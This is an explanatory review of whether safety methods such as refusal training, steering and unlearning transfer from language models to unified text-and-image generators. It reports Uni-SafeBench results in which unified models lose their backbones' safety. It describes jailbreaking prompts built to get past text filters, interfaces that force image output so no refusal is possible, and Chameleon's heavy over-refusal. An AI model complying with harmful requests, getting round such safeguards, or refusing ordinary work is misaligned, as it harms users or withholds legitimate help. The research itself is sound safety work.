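# Do safety techniques from language models transfer to unified multimodal generators?

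## Unified generators, three safety techniques and three meanings of transfer

A unified generator is a single model that both interprets and produces text and images, and sometimes video. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model, called the backbone, and training it further so that it can also generate images. Researchers developed safety techniques for language models by working with text. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, steering vectors shift its internal activations while it runs, and unlearning removes chosen knowledge. How well these techniques still work when the output is an image depends on how the model generates images and on what counts as working.

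In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a model unified if it supports at least one understanding task, such as answering a question about a photograph, and at least one generation task, such as producing an image from a caption. This definition doesn't specify how a model produces images, so it covers systems that do so in quite different ways. They use "unification" to mean the training that turns an initial model, usually a language model, into a unified one.

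### Images as tokens

A language model handles text as a list of whole numbers. *Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Google's Gemma, whose tokenizer turns "a small dog" into 235250, 2301 and 5929. Each number is a position in a vocabulary of 256,000 entries.

An image tokenizer does something similar for pictures. It is a separate network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder divides the picture into a grid, computes a vector for each cell and replaces that vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook. The index of that entry is an image token. The decoder turns a grid of entries back into pixels. Replacing the vectors loses some detail, which is one reason early models of this kind trailed diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps.

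Janus-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example because safety researchers still test it often. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, resize every image to 384 × 384 pixels. Their tokenizer shrinks each side by a factor of 16, giving a 24 × 24 grid of 576 image tokens, each chosen from 16,384 codebook entries. The sample code in DeepSeek's public *Janus-Series* repository uses the same number of tokens for every picture it generates. A separate vision encoder turns pictures that a user shows to the model into continuous features, without a codebook. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes the predecessor model, argued for this split because recognising a scene requires its broad meaning, while drawing one requires fine local detail.

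The grid, read out as a single line of tokens, is something a transformer can predict in the way it predicts a sentence. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, write the probability of an image as

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, c)$$

where $c$ is the text of the prompt, $x_k$ is the image token at position $k$, and $N$ is 576 for Janus-Pro. The choice of the first token depends on the prompt alone. The choice of the last depends on the prompt and on the 575 tokens before it. A causal mask enforces the order: as *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) sets out, it gives every later position an attention score of minus infinity, so that no token can draw on what comes after it.

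The same formula describes a language model writing an answer if $x$ stands for words. This is the main reason to hope that safety techniques might carry over. The training loss is also the same, with small adjustments. For image generation tasks, Janus computes the loss only on image tokens. *Emu3* (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, halves the weight of the loss on visual tokens so that they do not dominate the text tokens.

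### The start-of-image token

The start-of-image token, a special vocabulary entry, marks where text ends and a picture begins. In Liquid's training data, each captioned picture is one sequence of the caption, the start-of-image token, 1,024 image tokens and an end-of-image token. After training on millions of these sequences, the model is likely to produce image tokens right after a start-of-image token. Emu3 instead uses two markers, one for the start of the visual input and one for the start of the visual tokens, with the resolution written as text between them.

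In Janus-Pro the surrounding software plays a larger part. DeepSeek's sample code puts the user's prompt into chat format and appends the start-of-image token itself. The transformer processes the result, and its last activation goes to an image head, an output layer that scores codebook entries. The code does this twice for every token, once with the prompt and once with blank padding in its place, and combines the two sets of scores:

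$$l = l_u + s\,(l_c - l_u)$$

Here $l_c$ and $l_u$ are the scores with and without the prompt, and $s$ is the guidance strength, which the code sets to 5. This method, called classifier-free guidance, makes the picture match the prompt more closely. The code then samples one entry and feeds it back into the transformer. It runs this cycle 576 times, and then the decoder turns the entries into pixels.

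This loop cannot output words at any step. Hugging Face's *Janus*, a guide to the model in a widely used software library, tells users to pass a parameter that selects text or image, and adds that the model does not generate both in one output. The caller therefore chooses between text and an image, and the model cannot give a written refusal in image mode. By contrast, Liquid's single output layer scores the 256,000 text entries and 8,192 image codes together at every step, so nothing in the architecture prevents it from producing words when the caller expects a picture.

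### Design families

Janus-Pro, Liquid, Emu3 and Meta's Chameleon are all-token models, which predict both text and images as sequences of discrete tokens. But they differ in ways that matter for safety experiments.

| Model | Image size | Tokens per image | Codebook entries | Output layer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 8,192 | shared with text | trained from scratch |
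| Liquid | 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 8,192 | shared with text | Gemma-7B |
| Emu3 | 512 × 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 | shared with text | trained from scratch |
| Janus-Pro | 384 × 384 | 576 | 16,384 | separate image head | DeepSeek-LLM |

Emu3 is also less unified in practice than in pretraining. Its developers pretrained one model, then fine-tuned separate versions for generation and understanding, so applying a safety measure to one version does not change the other.

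Some models are borderline cases. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a successor to Emu3 with 131,072 codebook entries that needs a quarter as many tokens per image. An optional diffusion decoder renders the finished tokens at twice the resolution, and a further diffusion decoder produces continuous video from keyframes, so part of what a viewer sees in such a video comes from outside the transformer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained to predict image codes alongside words but released with an output layer that keeps only the text vocabulary. The released model is not a unified generator because it can read images but not generate them.

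Hybrid models write text token by token and make images by some other process inside the same system. Harmon, the subject of *Harmonizing Visual Representations for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), uses masked prediction, which fills in the hidden patches of an image from the visible ones in no fixed order. *Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) gives one language model two output heads. One predicts text tokens, and the other produces images and video by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns how to move from noise towards a picture. The sample code for JanusFlow, which shares a DeepSeek repository with Janus-Pro, passes the whole image through the language model 30 times and revises all of it at each pass, whereas Janus-Pro generates one cell at a time and never revises earlier cells.

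ByteDance's Bagel is also a hybrid. According to *G²TR* (2026), it has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active, and separate experts (blocks of weights) for understanding and generation that share self-attention over one sequence. Bagel can also write out intermediate thoughts before it generates an image (*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, 2025), so text can directly influence the image. Janus-Pro's image loop has no such stage.

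Hybrids differ in how far text and images share weights. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) built several versions from the same small language model. In the dense version, every token passes through the same layers. In the split versions, some or all of the visual tokens pass through their own branch, which interacts with the text only through attention. Joint training on both kinds of task helped understanding and hurt image generation in the dense version, and did the opposite when all visual tokens had their own branch. The arrangement probably matters for safety too, because a change to the weights that handle text acts directly on images in a dense model, but reaches the separate visual branch only through attention in a split one. The same researchers say that combining token-by-token text with diffusion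 or flow matching for images is now widely used, so results from all-token models may not hold for the newest systems.

Diffusion generators that only take a language model's representation of the prompt are further from being unified. In Alibaba's Qwen-Image, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL processes the user's request, and its last-layer activations go to a separate diffusion transformer, which makes the image (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) keeps that structure with a newer model, Qwen3-VL, whose weights stay frozen. In this arrangement, the language model supplies a numerical description rather than a written answer. In *Janus*, Wu, Chen and colleagues argued that an earlier system of this type was not truly unified, because the external diffusion model generates the image.

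Researchers use the term more loosely than that. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts Qwen-Image as a unified model, labelled "shallow fusion", and Bagel as "deep fusion". The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) sorts the field into diffusion-based, autoregressive (token by token) and hybrid models. A safety result for "unified models" may therefore come from a model with any of these designs. In what follows, Qwen-Image and similar models do not count as unified generators in the strict sense.

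### What each technique changes

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they have people compare answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the preferred ones more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, but they may leave the knowledge behind a harmful answer intact. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, say the resulting safety is often brittle for this reason. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield harmful output. They also need to check over-refusal, how often the model declines harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

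A steering vector changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token, without changing its weights. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually find this direction by taking a difference in means. For refusal, Li and colleagues follow a 2024 method by Arditi and colleagues. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's.

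$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_\ell(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_\ell(p)$$

Here $h_\ell(p)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $p$. If activations had only three components, and the averages were (2, 0, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 0, 1) for harmless ones, the vector would be (2, 0, 0), because whatever the two sets of prompts have in common cancels out. The researchers compute this vector at many layers and keep the one that controls refusal best on held-out prompts, which is called the refusal direction.

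Steering replaces each activation $h$ with $h + m\,r$. A positive $m$ pushes the model towards refusing, a negative $m$ pushes it away, and setting $m$ to zero restores the original model. Li and colleagues treat the single vector $r$ as a workable approximation, and they cite later researchers who hold that refusal depends on several directions. Researchers must also choose the token position at which to measure the vector, a choice that is easy to overlook in text. In DeepSeek's sample code, an image prompt ends with the start-of-image token, so a vector measured there may capture something different from one measured at the end of a question.

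Unlearning changes the weights so that a model no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, no rewording of the request will bring it out, but a model that has only stopped showing it may produce it again under an unusual prompt. Shakibania and colleagues state the goal for text as making every unsafe sequence of tokens improbable, and they list several methods. Some calculate an edit to the weights that replaces one stored fact with another. RMU finds the activations that go with an unwanted subject and trains the model to turn them into random noise. ELM trains a student copy of the model, guided by a teacher, to give harmful tokens a low probability.

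Concept erasure is unlearning for an image generator, which afterwards should no longer depict a chosen thing such as nudity or a company's logo. It grew up around diffusion models. In a standard version, a frozen teacher predicts the noise in a half-finished image with the concept in the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$. A student copy then learns to predict

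$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

whenever the concept comes up, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. This resembles the guidance formula in Janus-Pro with the sign reversed, so the student moves away from the concept where guidance would move towards it. Evaluators measure the concept detection rate, the share of generated images in which a classifier still finds the concept. They also check for collateral damage, often with FID, a distance between generated and real images as sets, where lower means closer to real.

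Steering and weight edits need access to a model's internals. Outsiders can apply them to Janus-Pro or Bagel, whose weights are public, but with closed systems they can only observe how the finished product behaves.

### Three meanings of transfer

Inherited safety means that the backbone's safety behaviour survives the addition of image generation. Suppose a backbone refuses to explain how to build a pipe bomb. Its safety has carried over in text if the unified generator made from it also refuses, and to images if the generator also refuses to draw the assembly steps. The natural test is to give both models the same requests.

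That test assumes a backbone with some safety behaviour to pass on, which several popular models lack. Emu3 and Chameleon did not start from a language model. Janus-Pro did, but its model card, DeepSeek's *Janus Pro 7B*, names the "base" versions of DeepSeek-LLM, which normally means the versions from before a developer trains a model to chat and to refuse harmful requests. If Janus-Pro turns out less safe than DeepSeek's chat model, this may be because it never had refusal training, so the result would not by itself show that image training destroyed any safety behaviour.

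A cross-modal effect occurs when an intervention made with text alone also changes what the model does with images. For example, a researcher might use written questions and answers to make a model forget a cartoon character, then ask it to draw that character. Niu and colleagues ran a similar but harmless experiment that added knowledge instead of removing it. They taught the language side of several models facts about invented people, then requested pictures that depended on those facts. Mainstream designs failed unless the model first wrote out its reasoning. This does not settle what happens with unlearning, but it shows that facts learned through text are not always available for image generation, even within one model. In the other direction, *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the choice of image tokenizer can affect how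 well a jointly trained model predicts text.

Reuse of the method means that the same kind of technique works once researchers have rebuilt and retrained it for image output. Emu3's developers did this for image quality rather than safety, by applying direct preference optimization to image tokens. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and language-model developers also use it to teach refusal. For each prompt, Emu3's developers generated eight to ten images, had three people rate them, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Human judges found that visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt improved, although automatic scores fell slightly on several benchmarks. Because the preference data consisted of images, the improvement did not carry over by itself from training on text.

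A single study can be evidence for transfer in one of these meanings and against it in another. If a unified generator draws what its backbone would have refused, but learns to decline after training on image requests, that is evidence against inherited safety and for reuse. The same training might leave the model's text answers unchanged, or make it refuse harmless questions. *OBLIVIATE* is a published example of a mixed result. Shakibania and colleagues argue that erasure methods for language models "do not transfer naively" to models that generate images token by token, and they present a rebuilt method that erases concepts from three such models. However, they took its template from diffusion models, so its success supports the reuse of concept erasure more directly than the reuse of unlearning methods developed for text.

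## Theoretical reasons to expect transfer or its failure

A technique developed on text should affect images to the extent that the same computation produces both. An all-token model shares much of this computation, since the same layers process the prompt whether the model then generates text or an image. Because of the causal mask, the prompt's activations are identical in both cases if its wording and formatting are the same. Any internal sign that a request is harmful exists before the first image token and is available to the image tokens through attention.

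### Shared weights and similar representations

*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that image generators can use what a model computes while reading text. Braun et al. took the activation of a single word, rescaled it, and put it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then produced an image from this prompt, with no extra decoder. When a model answers "Africa" to a question about where the biggest land animal lives, the activation of "animal" in the question produces a picture of an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer mentions elephants.

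Braun and colleagues calibrated the method on six models, including Liquid and Janus-Pro, and each drew all 12 test nouns correctly. They also asked five of the models up to 16 questions that described an object without naming it, and kept only those the model answered correctly. The last word of the description yielded the right object in at least two thirds of the questions. A stricter test used pairs of descriptions that ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree. Show-o2 drew both objects correctly in 8 of 30 pairs, and Bagel did so in only 2, no better than chance.

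Training on pictures can also affect a model's written answers. The same researchers trained small additions to the text layers using only pictures as targets, and the written answers of Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 improved on the stories used for training. But these experiments involve concrete objects, and a generator that can draw an elephant from a text activation may not respond to something as abstract as "this request should be refused".

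A broader argument is that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways, whatever data they learn from. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same items as close together. If separately trained networks converge like this, we might expect a single network that handles both kinds of data to represent them similarly too.

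The size of this agreement between vision and language models is in dispute. Huh and colleagues measured it on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures nearest to its picture according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 on this set, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. The overlap fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million items, while agreement between models of the same modality held steady. The paper concludes that images and text share broad categories but not fine structure, and that the gains from stronger language models level off.

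Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But they too find much weaker agreement between images and text than within either one. Coarse agreement may be enough for some safety purposes, such as telling weapons from flowers. It is less reassuring when a harmful request differs from a harmless one only in detail.

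Two models can have similar representations in different coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the vectors that most increase a model's tendency to produce particular words, and finds that the vectors from language and vision models mostly match after a rotation. A rotated word vector from a text-only model changed which object a vision-language model reported in an image. A vector copied without the rotation could point in an unrelated direction.

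In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the distributions of a model's internal representations for two kinds of input differ by at most $\delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the probabilities of any given type of output differ by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With $\delta = 0.02$, for example, refusal rates could differ by at most 0.1. The theorem concerns text and audio inputs with text output. By analogy, a model should refuse requests to explain something harmful and requests to draw it at similar rates if it represents them similarly and has the same possible outputs in both cases.

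### Where a model can still refuse

That condition often fails for images. A refusal is text, so a model can refuse only where it can still output text. Suppose that, given a harmful drawing request, a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a refusal and 0.1 to the start-of-image token. It refuses 90% of the time if its output is sampled from those probabilities. But if the interface inserts the start-of-image token, as the Janus sample code on GitHub does, the model never refuses, even though its weights and its activations on the prompt are the same.

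The loss used in refusal training shows why the model may be unprepared for this situation. In its simplest form, fine-tuning on a written refusal $r$ to a prompt $c$ minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Minimizing each term in the refusal-training loss raises the probability of a word in the refusal. At the position where the model chooses between words and a picture, this also lowers the probability of the start-of-image token. But no term covers the positions after that token, where the model picks image tokens. Training may still change the model's choice of image tokens, because the weights are shared, but it gives no direct signal about which pictures to avoid.

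An image generator could decline in other ways, such as producing a blank picture or a harmless substitute. Developers would have to train it to do so with examples that contain images, so they would be reusing the method rather than relying on inherited safety.

### Image tokens and separate encoders

A safety method that works by making certain tokens unlikely has no obvious target in image generation, because only the arrangement of many tokens makes a picture harmful. The word "bomb" carries much of its meaning by itself, but a token for a grey, slightly curved patch could belong to a pipe bomb or a drainpipe. Text differs only in degree, since dangerous instructions also consist mostly of ordinary words. Still, a text model can often identify a subject from a few words, while the first row of a picture may show only sky.

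*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) examines where Chameleon and Emu3 store the meaning of a user-supplied picture. The tokens inside the picture carry some information about its subject in the early layers but gradually lose it after about the tenth layer. The meaning collects instead at the end-of-image token. If the same happens when these models generate pictures, the clearest internal sign of a harmful picture would appear only once the picture was complete.

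Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between text and image activations, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer in Chameleon and fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3. Developers trained both models from scratch on text and images together, so joint training in one network doesn't guarantee a common representation. In Janus and VILA-U, which started from language models, text and image activations mixed in the late layers.

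The result for Janus is little evidence about image generation, though, because the images entered through a separate encoder that the model uses only for interpreting images. A model with this design might learn to recognise a violent photograph from that encoder's features but be unable to recognise the same scene in the tokens it is generating.

Image understanding and image generation also require different processing in the layers they share. *UniFork* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) used 500 prompts to measure how closely image activations match the text of the prompt at each layer. In a model specialised for generation, the match rose through the early layers and then fell as the model added spatial detail. In a model specialised for understanding, it kept rising. The base version of Emu3 had nearly the same rise and fall for both tasks, but the versions fine-tuned separately for generation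 and understanding each showed the pattern of the corresponding specialised model. Text-based interventions should therefore be more likely to affect images when applied to the early and middle layers than to the last ones.

### One concept, two directions

Steering depends on the direction that represents a concept, so the same vector can affect two modalities differently even when they share the concept. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose an activation into a few features, each with its own direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on the image and text representations of four vision-language encoders, including CLIP. They paired an image feature with a text feature when the two tended to be active on the same captioned pictures.

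One pair responded to baseball in both modalities, with a correlation of 0.67. The cosine distance between the two directions was 0.42, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Adding one unit of the text direction would therefore move an image representation only 0.58 units along its own baseball direction, with the rest of the movement in other directions. Across all four encoders, even the most strongly correlated pairs were some distance apart.

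Lee and colleagues could still steer images after matching text features to image features. They used captions to find the text feature for an object, looked up the corresponding image feature, and added its direction to picture representations. This retrieved pictures of the object more reliably than methods that force both modalities to share features during training. The result supports reusing the method rather than the text vector, since the vector that worked came from the image side.

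These encoders were trained to match pictures with captions and don't generate images, so the finding may not hold for a unified generator. By contrast, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports qualitative evidence that features overlap when multimodal language models process the same concept as an image and as text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that features with the same label can have different directions or different causal roles. A safety method could treat two features called "violence" as one only if they influenced the output in similar ways.

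### Whether understanding informs generation

Even if the relevant information exists inside a model, the generator may not use it. Niu and colleagues, whose experiment with facts about invented people appears above, also tested reasoning. In 300 prompts, the model had to calculate how many objects to generate, such as 3 − 2 erasers. Another 600 prompts set up arbitrary rules, for example that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and the model had to generate the animal that A represents. These 600 prompts came in pairs, and a model scored only if it got both right.

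| Model | Average on reasoning tasks | Use of newly taught facts |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Bagel | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Bagel, writing out its reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.44 |

*Scores from Niu and colleagues, where 1 is perfect.*

Bagel can evidently work out many of the answers, but it rarely does so when it draws directly. When the prompt includes the reasoning as text, the generator only has to follow an explicit description. Training can carry some of this ability over to direct drawing. After Bagel was trained on pictures it had made with written reasoning, its score without reasoning text on the easiest arithmetic prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.29.

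These results can be consistent with the elephant pictures because the two experiments tested the generator differently. Braun and colleagues selected an activation and placed it by hand where the generator would read the subject of the picture. In ordinary use, the generator has to find the relevant information itself. A safety judgement could therefore be present in the activations and still have little effect on the image.

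A model can also fail to act on problems with the request. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight unified models to make 1,050 impossible edits, such as drying out the third pond in a picture that has only one. No model declined more than 1.7% of them. The researchers counted a written refusal even if a picture followed, because some interfaces always return a picture. Five models whose reasoning they read went ahead without mentioning the problem in at least 96.8% of responses.

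Reminding Bagel that it could refuse raised its refusal rate on impossible edits from 0% to 55.0%, but a version fine-tuned for editing reached only 5.2%. Shi and colleagues trained another version on matched possible and impossible edits, and it declined 93.0% of the impossible ones and wrongly refused 0.8% of the possible ones. The requests were impossible rather than harmful, so the low initial rates don't measure safety training. The results after training do show that models can learn to decide whether to draw when training covers that decision.

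The best evidence that the two abilities can help each other comes from joint training. In the experiments with dense and split models described above, Wu and colleagues also trained a model to turn pictures of icons into vector-graphics code and code into pictures. Compared with learning one task alone, learning both raised the code-writing score from 80.6 to 81.7 and the drawing score from 80.2 to 86.5. Training on geometry diagrams also improved written answers to geometry problems, from 59.9% to 65.4% on one benchmark.

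One tested design kept text and user-supplied pictures in the language model's own layers and gave only the pictures being generated a separate branch. This avoided most of the losses seen in the other designs, so understanding and generation can help each other without sharing all their weights. The models generate images by flow matching. The gains came from training data that covered both directions of a task, whereas refusal training on text alone covers only one.

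### What each case predicts

In both cases, a model can refuse a drawing request when it is free to answer in words. The cases differ when the interface forces an image by inserting the start-of-image token. If harmfulness is part of a representation that guides the picture, a model with refusal training should still produce fewer harmful images than a comparable model without it. If refusal training mainly affects the choice of words, the two models should produce harmful images at about the same rate. Requests that name the harmful subject should also be easier to refuse than requests that only imply it, because models are poor at drawing what they have to infer.

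If text and image generation share representations, steering with a refusal direction measured on text should make images less harmful without ruining harmless ones. If they don't, that direction should have little effect or damage images generally, as a random vector of the same length would, and a vector measured during image generation should work better. The layer at which steering is applied should matter too. Braun and colleagues inserted text activations at different layers of Liquid and Janus-Pro. The latest tested layer at which the models still drew all 12 nouns was the sixth of 28 in Liquid and the eighth of 30 in Janus-Pro. Steering the prompt's activations at much later layers may therefore affect the image too weakly, although steering the image tokens themselves could still work.

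If text and image generation rely on a common store of knowledge, a model made to forget a character in text should also lose the ability to draw it, but if they reach that knowledge by separate routes, the model should still be able to draw the character. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) reports that unified models can draw things they fail to describe, which is consistent with separate routes. The result should also depend on the unlearning method. Lowering the probability of particular words at the text output need not affect Janus-Pro's separate image head, whereas scrambling the activations for a subject in early shared layers, as RMU could do, is more likely to affect the images.

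## Comparisons between unified models and the language models they were built on

Peng and colleagues built Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 malicious requests, to test whether unified generators inherit the safety of their backbone models. They tested 16 models: two language models, three vision-language models (which can read images but not generate them) and eleven unified models.

### The benchmark and its judge

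In three of the seven tasks, the model is asked to generate text (630 requests), a picture (390) or an edited version of a supplied picture (229). The other four tasks consist of 1,690 questions about pictures. The harm may lie in the picture, the question, both, or only their combination, as when a user shows a photograph of students and asks which would make the best maths tutor.

A language model drafted the requests, and annotators rewrote them to sound like they came from real users. The drafting instructions asked for jailbreaking text prompts and for picture prompts that would get past text filters, so models may do worse on these requests than on blunter ones.

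Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, judges each response twice. For the contextual verdict, it is given the response, the request and a summary of the harmful intent behind the request, and it labels a written response unsafe, safe or a refusal. For the intrinsic verdict, it is given only the response. Peng and colleagues call a response "both-safe" if it is safe by itself and either safe or a refusal in context. The judge labeled 50.2% of Bagel's edited pictures unsafe in context but 27.1% unsafe by themselves, since a small edit may look harmless to someone who doesn't know what the user asked for.

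Three expert annotators checked the judge's verdicts on 2,939 responses from various models and agreed with 94.4% of the contextual verdicts and 93.7% of the intrinsic ones. Agreement was high for written answers to malicious text requests (97.6% and 95.6%) and lowest for intrinsic verdicts on edited pictures (79.9%). Peng and colleagues also repeated many of the judgements with a much larger model from the same family. The larger model was stricter overall and rated 31.2% of responses unsafe in context, compared with 23.3% for the smaller judge. On text requests the two nearly matched, at 22.2% and 21.7%. The text comparisons are therefore fairly reliable, but the scores for pictures may be too lenient.

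### Written answers

| Model | Starting point | Unsafe in context | Refused | Both-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 1.9% | 27.3% | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.7% | 51.9% | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.7% | 30.8% | 66.0% |
| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.3% | 16.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | 3.2% | – | 96.5% |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.6% | 50.3% | 87.6% |
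| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.9% | 42.7% | 79.7% |

*Responses to the 630 malicious text requests, from Peng and colleagues.*

All five unified models built on a safety-tuned Qwen model are less safe than their backbone, even on these text-only requests. With 630 requests, sampling error is only a point or two, so even Show-o2's fall of 8.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the loss varies greatly, even within a model family. In the Tar family, whose image tokens are aligned with text, the larger version lost 32.1 points and the smaller one lost 8.9.

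Peng and colleagues call this "unification-induced safety degradation". They present it as an observation about current training methods and don't claim to have isolated a single cause. They also note that developers of unified models generally add no further safety training after unification.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never gives unsafe answers, but it explicitly refuses only 27.3% of the requests. The judge put another 70.8% of its responses in the safe category, which covers harmless answers that don't decline the request. General advice on computer security in reply to a request for malware would count. This category shrank to 43.5% of responses in Tar-7B, 38.4% in Show-o2 and 37.5% in Bagel. Show-o2 would look safer than its backbone if only refusals were counted, because it refuses almost twice as often, but it gives five times as many unsafe answers.

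Models that refuse more often may also refuse harmless requests. Uni-SafeBench can't measure this directly because all its requests are malicious, so Peng and colleagues used standard ability tests as a rough check. Chameleon, which its developers tuned for safety, was both-safe on 99.8% of the text requests. But it refused 82.7% of requests across the five tasks it could attempt, and it scored 0.245 for usefulness on ordinary questions about pictures, compared with 0.838 for Bagel. Chameleon wasn't built on an existing language model, so its safety isn't evidence of whether unified models inherit safety from the language models they were built on.

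A general loss of ability doesn't explain the pattern either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.741, Bagel 0.667 and Show-o2 0.499. Bagel kept more of its backbone's knowledge than Show-o2 did, but much less of its safety.

### The first-token probe

Peng and colleagues suggest that unification intensifies a conflict between giving precise safe responses and generating varied output. To look for signs of this, they measured the probabilities that three models assign to the first token of their answers to 630 unsafe text prompts.

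Their first measure, entropy, shows how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one token. If Bagel's value of 2.880 uses the natural logarithm, as above, it is equivalent to choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens.

Refusal mass is the probability that falls on tokens associated with refusing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues give a definition that probably resembles the one used here. They choose a set $R$ of the tokens most likely to begin a given model's refusals and add up their probabilities:

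$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

This takes much less compute than generating and judging whole answers. For the small model Gemma 2B, a set containing just one token separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well.

The refusal margin shows whether safety-related tokens beat the alternatives. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define a margin of this kind as

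$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the model's raw score for a token and $C$ is a set of tokens that begin compliant answers. A positive margin favours refusal. Under this definition, Qwen's margin of 7.544 would make its top refusal token about 1,900 times as likely as its top compliance token.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
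| Probability of the top token | 0.971 | 0.857 | 0.287 |
| Refusal mass | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.00002 |
| Refusal margin | +7.544 | −6.409 | −11.918 |
| Answers judged to be refusals | 27.3% | 30.8% | 16.2% |

*First-token averages and judged refusal rates from Peng and colleagues.*

The refusal masses are hard to reconcile with the refusal rates in the last row. If refusal mass estimated the chance of a refusal, Qwen would decline about 94% of the requests. One likely reason is the choice of tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), for example, uses a refusal set that contains "I" as well as "Sorry" and "cannot". "I" can begin a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", or a safe answer, such as "I understand that you're angry, and a calm conversation may help". A set that includes it would therefore count many of Qwen's safe answers as refusals.

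Bagel has the opposite mismatch. Its refusal mass implies about one refusal in 56,000 requests, but the judge found about 100 in 630, so most of Bagel's refusals must begin with tokens outside the set. The probe's ranking of the three models matches their both-safe scores but not their refusal rates, since Tar-7B refuses slightly more often than Qwen. The probe is better evidence that a model has lost its backbone's usual way of starting an answer than that it has lost the ability to refuse.

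Peng and colleagues also noticed that Tar sometimes produces image-related tokens in reply to text-only requests. That suggests some interference from image training, although they don't treat it as a main cause of the unsafe answers.

### Other explanations for the drop

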